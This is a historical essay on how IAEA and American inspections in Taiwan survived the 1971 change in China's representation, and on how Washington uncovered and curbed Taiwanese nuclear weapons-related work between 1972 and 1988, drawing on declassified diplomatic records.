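Eklund wanted to go to Beijing to discuss the inspections and China's participation in the Agency. The secretariat also considered inspecting quietly while telling the Chinese government every detail. In March it was thinking of sending inspectors in April. By April the plan was for May or June, but nobody went until October, so the staff were probably less confident than their legal argument suggests.

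By September Eklund had made up his mind. Popescu (1972) reported in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu* that, according to a director in the safeguards department, the secretariat would feel obliged to check the Canadian reactor that autumn unless the Board or the General Conference cancelled the agreements and forbade inspections. Neither body did so.

Three days after that telegram, on 29 September, Beijing told the UN Secretary-General that it would examine treaties from before the founding of the People's Republic on 1 October 1949 and decide which to recognise. The United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977) includes the statement, which called any multilateral treaty that Chiang's government had signed or ratified since then "illegal and null and void". That category covered the NPT. Beijing did not mention the safeguards agreements,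 which Taipei had made with the IAEA and, in one case, also with the United States.

The inspection took place from 23 to 25 October. According to *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (Aninoiu, 1972), the main government asking for it was Canada, which had supplied the reactor. The Agency sent Lewis Solem, the American head of its Far East section, who was also to check equipment from the United States. A Canadian diplomat told the Romanians that his government would explain to Beijing why inspections served the region's security, including China's. Aninoiu called the secretariat's legal reasoning a "pretext" and wanted to tell the Chinese embassy about the visit before it heard from someone else.

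The TRR was still under construction. The Romanian Embassy in Vienna reported on 29 November that the inspector had checked the progress of the work and met the people who would run the reactor, and that "nothing worrying" had come up. The embassy called this the Agency's first inspection in Taiwan, presumably meaning the first since the Board's decision or the first at this site, because the IAEA had been responsible for American items on the island since 1964.

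The embassy added that within two or three years Taiwan might produce 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year. It was not a reliable technical source, since it gave the reactor's size as "600 MWh", a unit of energy, not power. The plutonium figure is still possible, since the TRR would have made about 14 kilograms a year if it ran at full power every day, though no research reactor does.

### Beijing's refusal and Romania's silence

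The Romanian embassy considered the inspection "without a doubt, a violation" of the December resolution. It thought a complaint at the Board's next meeting would be normal but advised Romania against making one. A Chinese delegate's remarks at the UN about the Agency's work had convinced the Romanians that Beijing meant to stay out of the IAEA, at least for a time. The secretariat believed that ending the inspections would not bring China in, and the embassy agreed.

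It suggested that Romania's governor, Ursu, privately warn Eklund and the chairman of the Board that Romania would raise the matter formally if inspections continued. The secretariat was already planning another inspection for around mid-1973.

The next day the Romanians heard from Sung En-fan, a counsellor at the Chinese embassy in Vienna. Aninoiu reported on 30 November that Sung had described an approach by Canada's embassy in Beijing, which had tried to justify the inspections and get tacit approval for them. China's foreign ministry had told the Canadians clearly that it accepted no contact between the IAEA and Taiwan and rejected any further inspection.

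Fischer gives a different account in his 1997 history, writing that the Agency continued safeguards "with the tacit assent of Beijing". He was better placed to know than most people, but he was writing 25 years later and cites no Chinese statement. The telegram dates from the time, but it contains a Chinese diplomat's version of a conversation in another city, told to a government that had taken China's side.

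Both can be right if Beijing refused when asked and then took no action. It left its seat on the Board empty, although a Chinese governor could have demanded a vote on the agreements. Romania was ready to act on Beijing's behalf and was still waiting for a request. "Tacit assent" overstates what Beijing gave, and its inaction would have given the Agency little protection if it had changed its mind.

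### Using the IAEA's weak position against a reprocessing plant

In late 1972, American officials used the uncertainty to press Taiwan to stop trying to buy parts for a reprocessing plant from a German firm. On 8 December, little more than a week after the Chinese refusal reached Bucharest, officials of the US Atomic Energy Commission told Victor Cheng, the secretary general of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, that the plant would be uneconomic and hard for the IAEA to safeguard. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr 1999) collects the documents.

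The argument about safeguards rested on inspectors having to be at a reprocessing plant almost constantly, whereas occasional visits are enough for a reactor. The IAEA was already under pressure to end its low-level contacts with Taiwan. A permanent team there would attract far more attention and might force the Agency to break off contact altogether.

Abraham Friedman, a senior official at the Commission, went further when Cheng visited Washington in August 1973. If the IAEA left, the reprocessing plant would have no safeguards, and Friedman warned that this "could prejudice the entire ROC nuclear power program". The threat was serious because Taiwan was building American power reactors and would need American fuel. The American record of the meeting contains no reply from Cheng.

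Burr's documents show that American officials opposed the plant mainly because they feared it could produce material for weapons, or at least give that impression, and that they put this more gently to the Taiwanese. Friedman's argument mattered less, and it left out the American right to resume inspections if the IAEA withdrew. But that right might not have helped much at a German-built plant, which would come under the trilateral agreement only while it held American material. There was also a real risk that the IAEA would leave, since Beijing had just demanded it. Taiwan therefore had reason to keep its nuclear programme modest if it wanted to keep the inspectors and the fuel supply that depended on them.

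### The end of American recognition

The arrangement faced a second legal threat on 1 January 1979, when the United States stopped recognising the Republic of China. If the 1972 cooperation agreement between Washington and Taipei had lapsed when diplomatic relations ended, most of the trilateral agreement would have lapsed too.

Congress prevented this in section 4(c) of the Taiwan Relations Act. The section approves keeping in force all treaties and other international agreements between the United States and Taiwan that were in force on 31 December 1978, "unless and until terminated in accordance with law". It covered both the cooperation agreement and the trilateral one, although it does not single out nuclear agreements. AIT and TECRO acknowledge this in the preamble to their 2013 agreement, which is among the White House papers. Section 4(b)(5) stops American agencies from using the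 loss of recognition as a reason to refuse a licence for nuclear exports to Taiwan.

President Carter gave notice to end the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, and it expired a year later, but Washington chose to keep the nuclear agreements. It had good reason to, because it was supplying the fuel for Taiwan's power reactors and had recently made Taiwan stop weapons-related work.

An act of Congress could not bind the IAEA, the third party to the agreement. The Agency could have argued that the agreement had lapsed because neither it nor the United States still recognised the government that had signed it. But it had already decided in 1972, when only its own recognition had changed, that such a change did not cancel a safeguards agreement. After inspecting on that basis for seven years, it would have struggled to explain why an American decision should count for more than its own Board's.

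### Beijing joins the Agency

China applied to join the IAEA in 1983 and became a member in 1984. Fischer gives some of the credit to Hans Blix (Eklund's successor), a senior Japanese member of the IAEA's staff and the government of Pakistan, who had all encouraged Chinese officials to join.

After the Board's decision, China could have taken up the existing Chinese seat at any time without applying for membership. But Taipei had ratified the Agency's Statute in 1957, and by taking over that membership Beijing would have implicitly accepted that the ratification was lawful. Fischer concludes that Beijing applied as a new member to avoid this, in line with its policy of recognising nothing that Taipei had done since 1949.

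If Beijing had applied this policy consistently, it would also have rejected the safeguards agreements of 1969 and 1971, because Taipei had signed both in the name of China. Fischer mentions no demand by Beijing to reject them. He describes an "informal understanding", without naming the parties, that the trilateral agreement would continue to apply and would be extended to everything nuclear on the island. He judges that nobody, including the People's Republic, had an interest in withdrawing the inspectors.

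When Beijing joined the NPT in 1992, it repeated its position of twenty years earlier that Taipei's signature and ratification were illegal. It considers Taiwan part of China, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state and does not require to accept full-scope safeguards. In its view, therefore, Taiwan's membership of the NPT cannot be the reason for the inspections. The United States, by contrast, considers Taiwan bound by the treaty as a territory without nuclear weapons. The IAEA does not have to choose between these positions, because the trilateral agreement does not depend on the NPT and is older than Beijing's membership of either the treaty or the agency.

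The Agency's choice of names for Taiwan also helps keep inspections going. Its 1972 report lists Taiwan's two safeguards agreements under "China, Republic of", with a footnote disclaiming any opinion on legal status. A few pages later it lists the reactors under "China". When the IAEA used "China, Republic of" again in its report for 1976, the UN Secretary-General issued a note drawing attention to Resolution 2758 and to Beijing's statement of September 1972. Today the Agency writes "Taiwan, China", but old documents have kept their titles, so the IAEA website still offers the text of an agreement with "the Republic of China".

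The main evidence of Beijing's attitude today is that it has a seat on the Board and tolerates the inspections. According to White House papers from 2014, Taiwan had also established relationships with civilian authorities on the mainland over nuclear safety. Publicly approving the inspections would be awkward for Beijing because it would mean endorsing an agreement that Taipei signed as the government of China, but Beijing can let them continue without commenting on who signed.

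### Why the inspections survived

The lawyers' argument mattered in 1972 because it made inspection the default. Anyone who wanted inspections to stop had to persuade the Board to act, and nobody tried. The law does not explain why, since the Board could have released the Agency from the trilateral agreement on six months' notice. The secretariat had also shown that it could end its other dealings with Taiwan within a year.

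Beijing's absence from the IAEA helped keep the inspections going at first. While the Chinese seat was empty, other governments had to guess what China wanted, and Romania decided not to start a dispute on behalf of a country that might not care about the result. Beijing's absence can explain only the period up to 1984. By the time a Chinese delegate could raise the matter, the inspections had been going on for twelve years, and stopping them would have needed a better reason than in 1972.

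American officials clearly believed that the Agency was safe only while few people noticed it. The telegrams suggest that the aim was more to avoid debate than to keep the inspections secret. The Romanians knew the dates of the October visit and the inspector's name in advance, and intended to tell the Chinese. The secretariat did avoid a public discussion in which governments would have had to take sides. Avoiding such a discussion is probably less important now that Taiwan's regulator publishes the inspectors' visits.

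China's interest in a Taiwan without nuclear weapons is the only one of these explanations that fits the whole period. A government with that interest would have harmed itself by driving out the inspectors. But there is little direct evidence for this explanation. Canada made the argument to Beijing in 1972 and got a flat refusal, so at that point China put its claim to the island first, at least in what it said. In October 1976 Chinese diplomats in Washington complained privately about Taiwan's nuclear work and accused the United States of abetting it. Burr thinks the remarks may have been perfunctory, though the American official who read the report of them found them "perturbing".

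Other governments also wanted inspections in Taiwan to continue. Japan was concerned for its own security, Canada for the reactor it had sold, and the United States for its exports and its new relationship with Beijing. The full-scope agreement that the NPT required would have served these interests better, but the secretariat had to abandon it because Taipei had not signed in time. The secretariat could keep the trilateral agreement, which had been signed with three days to spare.

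## Finding and stopping weapons-related work, 1973 to 1978

In November 1972, a few weeks after the IAEA's inspector visited the unfinished research reactor, the CIA completed an estimate of Taiwan's nuclear intentions. Its analysts judged that the government intended to develop "the capability to fabricate and test a nuclear device". They expected the reactor to make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but thought Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978.

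They also doubted that Taiwan would go on to test or stockpile weapons. According to Burr's summary, they thought a bomb might provoke Beijing and would alienate Japan and the United States, on which Taiwan depended for its security. But Taiwan's leaders had reasons to want the option of building one. President Nixon had visited Beijing that February, and they could not be sure how long American protection would last.

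American officials pushed back their estimates of when Taiwan could have a bomb. *GRC's Atomic Weapons Program* (Shoesmith and Thomas, 1971), an exchange of letters, records that Bruce Billings, the US embassy's science adviser, thought a weapon was at least five years away and probably much further. Billings was reassured by the disorganization at the Chungshan Institute, the military's research centre, where most of the work covered topics that others had explored twenty years earlier. In 1974 the CIA also estimated that a device was "five years or so" away. The earliest date had thus slipped from 1976 to about 1979, which looks more like the government was keeping the option of a bomb open than rushing to build one.

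### How much plutonium Taiwan could make and separate

The Romanian embassy put the reactor's output at 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the usual rule of thumb gives 9 to 10 kilograms. Both estimates were large enough to worry about because they exceed the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) was building a "hot laboratory", a shielded facility where staff could separate plutonium from used fuel on a small scale. Victor Cheng of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council put its capacity at about 15 grams a year, according to research by David Albright and Corey Gay that the Taipei Times reported. But Cheng had given a figure of about 300 grams, 20 times as much, when he visited the State Department in March 1973, according to the department's telegram on the meeting, *ROC Nuclear Research*. A month before that visit, the US embassy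 had heard that the laboratory would produce only a few grams.

The time needed to collect one significant quantity is:

years = 8,000 grams ÷ grams separated per year

This gives more than 530 years at 15 grams and about 27 years at 300 grams. The reactor could make nearly 40 grams a day at full power, so Cheng's figure of 300 grams was about eight days' production, and the 15-gram figure was less than half a day's.

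Separating the plutonium was therefore the limiting step. State Department scientists acknowledged in April 1973 that running the reactor at full capacity for a year could give Taiwan enough plutonium for a test weapon, but only if it could reprocess the fuel. So American diplomats spent the next few years trying to stop Taiwan from acquiring a larger reprocessing plant, and left the reactor alone until 1977. Cheng's figures were reassuring only as long as the laboratory stayed small, because chemists who had learned to separate grams of plutonium would be better able to build and run a larger plant.

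### 1973: the German plant and the American study team

Taiwan had been trying to buy a reprocessing plant for years. The Nixon administration vetoed a sale from the United States in 1969, and an attempt to buy from France also failed. The US government learned of the next attempt when the West German embassy asked about safeguards in November 1972.

Cheng described the German plant as a small laboratory exercise that would cost $250,000. Other information reaching the State Department suggested it could handle fifty tons of fuel a year. If all of that were used power-station fuel, which is roughly 1% plutonium, the plant could separate about 500 kilograms of plutonium a year.

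Taiwan had no such fuel. The State Department (1975) later told its embassy that the island's first nuclear power station would not open until 1977 and that large amounts of used fuel would not accumulate until the mid-1980s. A plant of that size would therefore have had little to process in its first several years except fuel from the TRR.

Burr's documents show that the United States tried to stop the sale by pressing Taiwan and West Germany at the same time. On 15 January 1973 the American ambassador told Taiwan's foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, that the United States opposed the purchase. Five days later the State Department had a report that Taiwan had already signed a contract with the German firm Uhde. The US ambassador in Bonn pressed the West German foreign ministry, where a senior diplomat replied that commercial interests made the sale hard to stop but promised to get it under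 control. Shen still insisted that his government had not decided. By 7 February Uhde had backed out under pressure from the ministry, and the next day Shen announced that Taiwan had decided not to buy.

Burr leaves open whether the German withdrawal caused Shen's decision. The timing suggests it did, or at least made the decision easy, because there was no longer a plant to buy. The American protests to Taipei may have mattered less than the ones to Bonn.

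American officials disagreed about what the affair meant. Billings, just back from Taipei, telephoned the State Department to say he saw no problem with the programme. The embassy was more concerned. It reported in late February that Taiwan treated the TRR as a military secret, that an admiral controlled it, and that its lack of a research programme was drawing comment. In April the department's intelligence bureau concluded that Taiwan had no current plans to develop weapons systematically, but the bureau's scientists admitted that Taiwan might still intend to, even without hard evidence of it.

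To learn more, Richard Sneider, a senior State Department official, proposed sending a "study team" to Taiwan. He told Cheng that the visit was a way to advance nuclear cooperation. Privately, the department also wanted the team to identify the "coterie" in Taipei that favoured weapons and find out how far the group had got.

On 12 October, before the team left, American officials learned that Taiwan had been talking to Belgian and French companies about another reprocessing plant. Rometsch, the IAEA's inspector general, had also worried about a French purchase, and he told the US mission in Vienna of reports that Taiwan was seeking a pilot plant from French sources, according to *Nuclear Safeguards in ROC*, a State Department telegram from the early 1970s.

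The team visited Taiwan in November. Its members told Shen they had picked up hints that some people in the government saw reprocessing as a way to keep a military option, and warned that American nuclear cooperation was at risk. Shen answered that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea of a reprocessing plant. William Gleysteen, the embassy's second-ranking diplomat and a member of the team, would not guarantee that the matter was settled. He advised Washington to go straight to Chiang Ching-kuo, the premier and Chiang Kai-shek's son, if anything else came up.

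Diplomacy that year had stopped a purchase and produced a spoken promise. INER kept its hot laboratory, which was still under construction, and the TRR had started up in April.

### 1976: a pledge to stop reprocessing

The State Department continued to argue that Taiwan had no civilian need to reprocess. In a May 1975 telegram, it told the embassy that reprocessing plants were expensive and risky, that no country with a commercial-size plant was then reprocessing commercially, and that a power company could leave used fuel in ponds. It was also studying whether several countries might share a regional plant outside Taiwan. The economic arguments were sound, but they would not persuade anyone who wanted plutonium for non-economic reasons.

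In the summer of 1976, US embassies reported that Taiwan was again negotiating to buy a plant. Rometsch was meanwhile inspecting the TRR and related facilities, and what he found made him suspect secret reprocessing work at INER. The visits also raised suspicions that INER had diverted fuel rods, but Burr's documents do not establish what happened.

The press made the suspicion public on 30 August. The *Washington Post* headline reported that Taiwan was already reprocessing fuel, although Rometsch told American diplomats he had said only that a pilot plant could eventually be used for reprocessing. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Briefing on Taiwanese Reprocessing* (1976) records that officials briefed three members of Congress that afternoon and explained that the evidence was less definite than the newspapers implied.

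The State Department said it had "conclusive evidence" of a secret programme at INER to acquire reprocessing technology. On that basis the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, formally demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. Taiwan's government promised in a note of 12 September that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing".

Unger then met Chiang and pressed him about the pilot plant in particular. Chiang tried to obscure the issue but agreed to stop the work. A few days later he and his cabinet declared publicly that Taiwan had no intention of developing nuclear weapons or obtaining reprocessing technology. The State Department had told Unger not to express satisfaction with any assurance, because it meant to keep watching Taiwan.

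When Unger told Chiang in October that this monitoring would continue, Chiang offered to host American scientists permanently, at Taiwan's expense, and to let them work anywhere in the nuclear field. Unger advised against accepting because a permanent American presence might imply that Washington was dissatisfied with the IAEA's inspectors. He suggested periodic visits by expert teams instead, and saw Taipei's offer as an opportunity to arrange them.

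Chiang gave a pledge in 1976, but INER could still use both the hot laboratory and the reactor afterwards. Taiwan closed the laboratory and suspended the reactor only in the spring of 1977, after the Americans had judged the pledge inadequate. *Declassified*, an article in The Diplomat's series of the same name, describes the September understanding as an agreement to shut down Taiwan's nuclear programme for good. That date is common, but it is too early.

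### 1977: closing the laboratory and suspending the reactor

American doubts about the pledge surfaced within about two months. Burr's documents show that Unger questioned one of Taiwan's ambassadors about reprocessing in November 1976, and the ambassador replied that Taiwan "would be stupid" to seek such facilities after giving its assurances. In early January 1977 the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. Unger protested again, this time to Frederick Chien, the vice foreign minister, who seemed bewildered and promised to look into it.

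Later that month a team of American government experts inspected Taiwan's facilities and explained which kinds of research Washington now found unacceptable. INER's leaders then "sat in deep silence for several minutes", according to the embassy's cable. The team was concerned about the hot laboratory and work on producing heavy water, which would have made it easier to run reactors like the TRR without foreign supplies. Unger thought the findings confirmed that INER was carrying out a government decision to acquire the means to make a nuclear explosive. He recommended a strong stand against the whole research programme, no longer just against reprocessing.

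In March someone who was most likely an IAEA inspector met Joerg Menzel, a member of the American team, in Tokyo and told him about an exit from the TRR's fuel pond that the Agency had not put under safeguards. Cameras and seals on the declared route were of little use if INER could take rods out through another opening and leave dummies to be counted in their place.

Burr (2007) writes in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* that Taiwanese officials apparently tried to keep the IAEA from learning about the exit. The inspectors blamed a lack of cooperation by Taiwan more than any fault in their own methods. The exit showed that Taiwan had an opportunity to remove fuel and had perhaps tried to hide that opportunity, but nobody had found a diversion, so there was no proof that any fuel had been removed.

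This discovery, along with other deceptive practices at the reactor, led the new Carter administration to demand much more than a pledge. Unger called on Chiang on 28 March with an oral presentation, written talking points and a formal note. The State Department had also sent the embassy a draft of the reply it wanted from Taiwan. Its main demands were that Taiwan should:

- suspend operation of the TRR
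- end all activities involving or leading to material usable in weapons, and redirect the facilities concerned to other work
- transfer all its plutonium to the United States
- put all present and future nuclear facilities under the American cooperation agreement
- avoid any activity that, after consultation, the United States judged useful for developing a nuclear explosive

The last demand gave Washington the power to decide whether Taiwan could do research with both civilian and military uses. Washington could prohibit an experiment even if Taiwan described it as civilian.

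Chien accepted on 12 April. According to the *Editorial Note* in the State Department's official documentary history of the period, Taiwan made one minor exception, about how to notify the IAEA that the reactor had stopped. The department considered the exchange of notes a formal agreement between the two governments. On 29 April Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, informed Carter that INER had orders to end its heavy-water reactor project and close the hot laboratory, and Carter wrote "Good" in the margin.

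By early May, Unger had reported that Taiwan had closed the laboratory, stopped the TRR and ended the deal with the Dutch firm. He thought the leadership had made an honest but reluctant effort to comply. Only a few people at INER knew why the reactor was down. Officials had told the rest that it was undergoing routine maintenance. Cheng warned the Americans that a long shutdown would make people suspicious.

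Taiwan explained the plutonium work differently. The Taipei Times (2004) quoted a speaker named Yang as saying that scientists had studied mixed uranium and plutonium oxide as a possible fuel for power stations, and had stopped when Carter called for a ban on reprocessing plutonium as fuel. Such research was respectable at the time, but in 1978 American officials were still complaining about an INER laboratory designed to produce plutonium metal. The metal is normally needed for a bomb but not for oxide fuel, so Yang's account explains only part of what INER had built.

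### The conditions for restarting the reactor

Taiwan wanted to restart the TRR. Washington sent Unger its terms in December 1977 in a State Department telegram, *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977), parts of which are still redacted. The Americans wanted agreement on used fuel, safeguards and research before the reactor could run.

Taiwan would ship all used fuel, once it had cooled, to a site the United States chose, and would pay for preparation and transport. The United States would take responsibility after that. In the meantime, the IAEA would measure the fuel in the pond, watch staff move it into dry storage and seal each storage location. Staff would have to move fuel often enough to keep no more than about 50 elements in the pond, a quarter of the reactor's core.

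These terms addressed the problem of the hidden exit without depending on anyone to find other hidden exits. Fuel in a pond is fairly easy to move, but fuel in sealed dry storage is hard to move without breaking a seal. Keeping only a small stock in the pond would also leave less fuel to steal and less for inspectors to count.

Washington also asked for a joint programme to improve cameras and instruments. It restated its right under the 1977 notes to "unlimited access to all ROC nuclear facilities on a continuing basis", a general right that the IAEA did not have.

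It accepted most of INER's research plans. It wanted no chemical analysis of used fuel until the two governments agreed on how to distinguish analysis from reprocessing, since both begin by dissolving fuel and separating its contents. INER could continue paper studies of heavy-water reactors but could not take a design further without American agreement. INER had also stopped separating americium from plutonium, a step that cleans up old plutonium for handling.

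The biggest change the Americans proposed was converting the TRR from natural uranium to fuel containing about 20% uranium-235. Natural uranium has some 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 20% enrichment the ratio is only four to one, so the reactor would turn far less uranium-238 into plutonium for the same power. Taiwan would also have to buy enriched fuel from abroad, which would remove the other feature that had made the reactor attractive for a weapons programme. The United States offered to supply the fuel.

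The TRR could use natural uranium for up to two years while awaiting conversion. The two governments could agree on a longer period if conversion proved impracticable or if events outside Taiwan's control delayed it. The reactor resumed operation in 1978, though Burr could not establish the month.

The longer period turned out to be necessary. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* describes five years of meetings that produced little. Canada agreed in April 1978 to pay for transporting 470 used elements, more than two full cores, but in September 1980 it was still promising to look for the money. American and Taiwanese engineers met in May 1979 to discuss a feasibility study and decided to continue their studies. A US laboratory finished a conversion plan in June 1980, but INER disparaged it that October and proposed its own plan for a partial conversion.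 Taiwan did not agree to a work plan in writing until June 1982.

Whatever its intentions, INER had a good reason to delay the conversion, because it could keep using the TRR in its original form until the work was done. The United States had given up its best means of speeding up the conversion by letting the reactor restart first. The reactor therefore remained able to produce plutonium after the 1977 crisis, and the United States had to deal with it again in 1988.

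### 1978: laser research and another promise

In early 1978 an American official advising Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, wrote of a "lingering suspicion" that bomb-related work was continuing in Taiwan, though it was unclear whether anyone intended it for a bomb. Another US team arrived at the end of July and this time concentrated on the Chungshan Institute. The institute's director, General Tang, did not want the visitors or support his government's statements against nuclear weapons.

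The team found signs of secret work on enriching uranium by laser isotope separation. In this method, a finely tuned laser excites atoms of uranium-235 but not uranium-238, so that engineers can separate the two. A successful programme could have given Taiwan bomb material without either the TRR or a reprocessing plant. The team could not rule out similar work elsewhere.

The State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) is a telegram containing the American response, a letter from Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to Chiang, who had become president. Vance wrote that the laser work had raised "the most serious doubts" about whether nuclear exports to Taiwan could continue, including those under a pending licence for new power reactors. His threat was stronger because Congress had just passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which allowed the government to suspend exports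 if a country broke its nuclear agreements.

Vance accepted that people might have been uncertain before July whether the 1977 agreement allowed laser research, and that nobody had deliberately tried to get around it. The dispute was over point three, under which Taiwan was to end activities leading to "the development of uranium enrichment and heavy-water-production capabilities". American officials read "capabilities" to include early research as well as production. They admitted that the status of some laser work was unclear, but concluded that all of it could contribute to enrichment and told Taiwan to stop.

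Unger was also to complain that INER had not converted its plutonium-metal laboratory to other work in the 15 months since the agreement. He asked for an assurance that no Taiwanese scientist would work on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production at INER, at the Chungshan Institute, or anywhere else in Taiwan or abroad.

Chiang was angrier than Unger had ever seen him. He said Washington should take his word, and complained that it was treating Taiwan in a way that few other countries would tolerate. Within a week he nevertheless gave the assurance, writing that his government was doing no research in the three sensitive fields and had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device". He denied that the Chungshan Institute's work had anything to do with weapons.

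Chiang again invited American scientists to work in Taiwan for long periods, to prevent misunderstandings. Unger, who had opposed the idea two years earlier, now thought it useful. Washington had told him to be polite but noncommittal if Chiang raised it, and to point out that several groups of American scientists had visited in the past 18 months. A resident scientist would have seen more of the daily work than a visiting team, but might have been less free to ask for a locked room to be opened if Taiwan had paid and placed them.

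American officials drew different conclusions from the episode. State Department intelligence staff found Chiang's reply highly reassuring and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission there was no evidence of a weapons programme, though some of INER's projects needed close scrutiny. According to the National Security Archive, the research group that publishes Burr's documents, the US embassy concluded that year that Taiwan was keeping its weapons option open. Both could be right if Taiwan had stopped building weapons-related facilities but wanted to keep its scientists and their skills. In January 1979, after Washington switched recognition to Beijing, the embassy reported that a senior official at a defence symposium in Taiwan had argued for developing nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer." Others at the meeting opposed him.

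### Who found what

The declassified papers support a rough division of credit. A dash in the table means that they show no significant part in the find.

| Find | IAEA inspectors | US visiting teams | Intelligence and embassy reports | Supplier governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German reprocessing plant, 1972–73 | – | – | Learned of its size and the signed contract | West Germany disclosed the sale and stopped it |
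| Approaches to French, Belgian and Dutch firms, 1973–77 | Rometsch had heard of a French approach | – | Probably the main source | – |
| Suspected reprocessing work at INER, 1976 | Rometsch's inspection raised the alarm | – | Reported new purchase talks | – |
| Purpose of the hot laboratory and heavy-water work, 1977 | – | Made the main assessment | Had reported on the laboratory since 1973 | – |
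| Unsafeguarded exit from the fuel pond, 1977 | Probably found it | Heard about it from the finder | – | – |
| Laser enrichment work, 1978 | – | Found signs of it | May have prompted the visit | – |

The IAEA was most effective at the reactor, where it could count listed fuel and had a right to enter the building. It helped little with purchases abroad, which left no trace at a Taiwanese site until equipment arrived, or with research at a military institute. American teams could ask what a project was for as well as where material was. The US government could also cut off reactor fuel, so a tip from an inspector in Tokyo led within three weeks to a demand to shut the reactor.

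The contribution of intelligence is the hardest to judge. The CIA recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear establishment, and many writers have assumed that Chang Hsien-yi, the INER deputy director who left for the United States in 1988, was already informing on it in the 1970s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of a book on the subject, denies this and infers that the Americans had another source or sources. If so, a human source may have prompted some of the discoveries that the table credits to visiting teams.

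The US government released the December 1977 terms and Vance's letter in 2015, but it has withheld other important papers. Burr could not obtain Taiwan's note of 12 April 1977, the record of Unger's meeting with Chiang or the reasons for the 1978 visit. The State Department removed the name of the person who reported the pond exit, and censors cut most of the special safeguards for the TRR from the released terms. Historians know the wording of point three because American diplomats quoted it to Chiang when they accused his scientists of coming close to breaching it.

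## Closing the reactor in 1988

After the dispute over laser research, the Americans had little to complain about for several years. According to Burr, their experts visited again in May 1979, found INER's staff "highly cooperative" and saw no research that worried them. *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel* (Negroponte, 1986), a State Department memorandum of 13 March, called the safeguards "adequate" and the reactor's research programme acceptable. If later accounts are right, Taiwan's military had by then ordered INER to be ready to make a bomb within months, and INER's deputy director had been reporting to the CIA for about two years.

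### Preparing to build a bomb on order

David Albright and Andrea Stricker argue in their book on the programme that Taiwan wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons quickly, without keeping any in stock. According to the summary by the Institute for Science and International Security, General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER in 1985 to become able to produce weapons within three to six months. The military thought it could hold out no longer than that once a Chinese attack began. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, which discusses the book and the documents the National Security Archive published alongside it in 2019, describes a similar aim. A few months would presumably have been too short for either Beijing or Washington to stop the work.

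Most of the preparation for a nuclear weapon needed no plutonium. Scientists simulated explosions on computers, tested high explosives and ran "cold" tests, which involve no nuclear explosion. Taiwan had decided early not to test a complete weapon, because the island was too small for an underground test and a test at sea would have been politically impossible.

INER's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, told a historian at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, that the plan was to hide a small nuclear bomb in the spare fuel tank of a fighter Taiwan was developing itself, which could then fly about 800 kilometres (Lo and Chung, *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*). Under this plan, the pilot would be unmarried and would know that he would probably not come back, but not what the aircraft was carrying.

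Taiwan still needed a way to get plutonium out of used fuel. The institute's summary describes a secret, fairly large separation plant under construction in the 1980s. According to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, work began in 1987 on a set of hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. The plant and the hot cells are probably the same project.

Negroponte's memorandum gives an idea of how much this plant would have had to do. The TRR discharged 180 used fuel rods a year, and about 2,000 were in storage by March 1986. If the reactor made about 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, as the usual rule of thumb suggests, then:

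plutonium per rod = 9,000 grams ÷ 180 rods = 50 grams

The stored rods would have contained about 100 kilograms of plutonium, or roughly 12 of the IAEA's significant quantities. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the reactor ran at full power for 250 days every year. INER would have needed 160 rods to obtain one significant quantity, so it would have had to process one or two rods a day to meet Hau's deadline. Its old hot laboratory could have processed about six a year, even at the higher of the two capacities Taiwanese officials had quoted in the 1970s.

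Taiwan therefore had plenty of fuel in January 1988 but no working plant that could process it fast enough. Burr writes that it had not yet separated any plutonium. Hau's three to six months was a goal that Taiwan could not have met that winter. In *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung cites experts who thought the programme was near completion, which may be fair for the design work but not for the plutonium. Burr also mentions a senior Taiwanese officer's claim that Taiwan had achieved a controlled nuclear reaction at about this time. This is little evidence of progress towards a weapon, since any working reactor sustains such a reaction and the TRR had done so since 1973.

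Much of this story depends on memory. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the book draws on declassified papers but also on long interviews with Chang. The bomber plan described above comes from Chang alone, and the account of Hau's order probably also rests mainly on interviews. The figures for the reactor's fuel come from an official memorandum written at the time.

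### What lay outside the inspectors' reach

Inspectors could track the TRR's fuel, but the computer codes, explosives tests and aircraft involved no listed item. Even a full-scope agreement would not have covered them, because such agreements apply to nuclear material.

INER bought the separation plant's sensitive equipment piecemeal, mostly from European suppliers, so no exporter had a complete plant to report. Under the inventory rules, building the plant may not have broken either safeguards agreement as long as it held no nuclear material or American equipment, but it did break the pledges Taiwan gave Washington between 1976 and 1978.

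Burr places the hot cells in INER's compound, where inspectors came regularly to check the reactor. According to FAS's *Taiwan*, INER also shared a site and a security perimeter with the military's Chungshan Institute. An inspector could therefore be a short walk from secret work and have no right to inspect it.

Taiwan also had an innocent explanation for almost everything. Albright told Cheung that its cover stories were "unbelievably good" and that American officials did not know how to get past them.

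### Chang Hsien-yi

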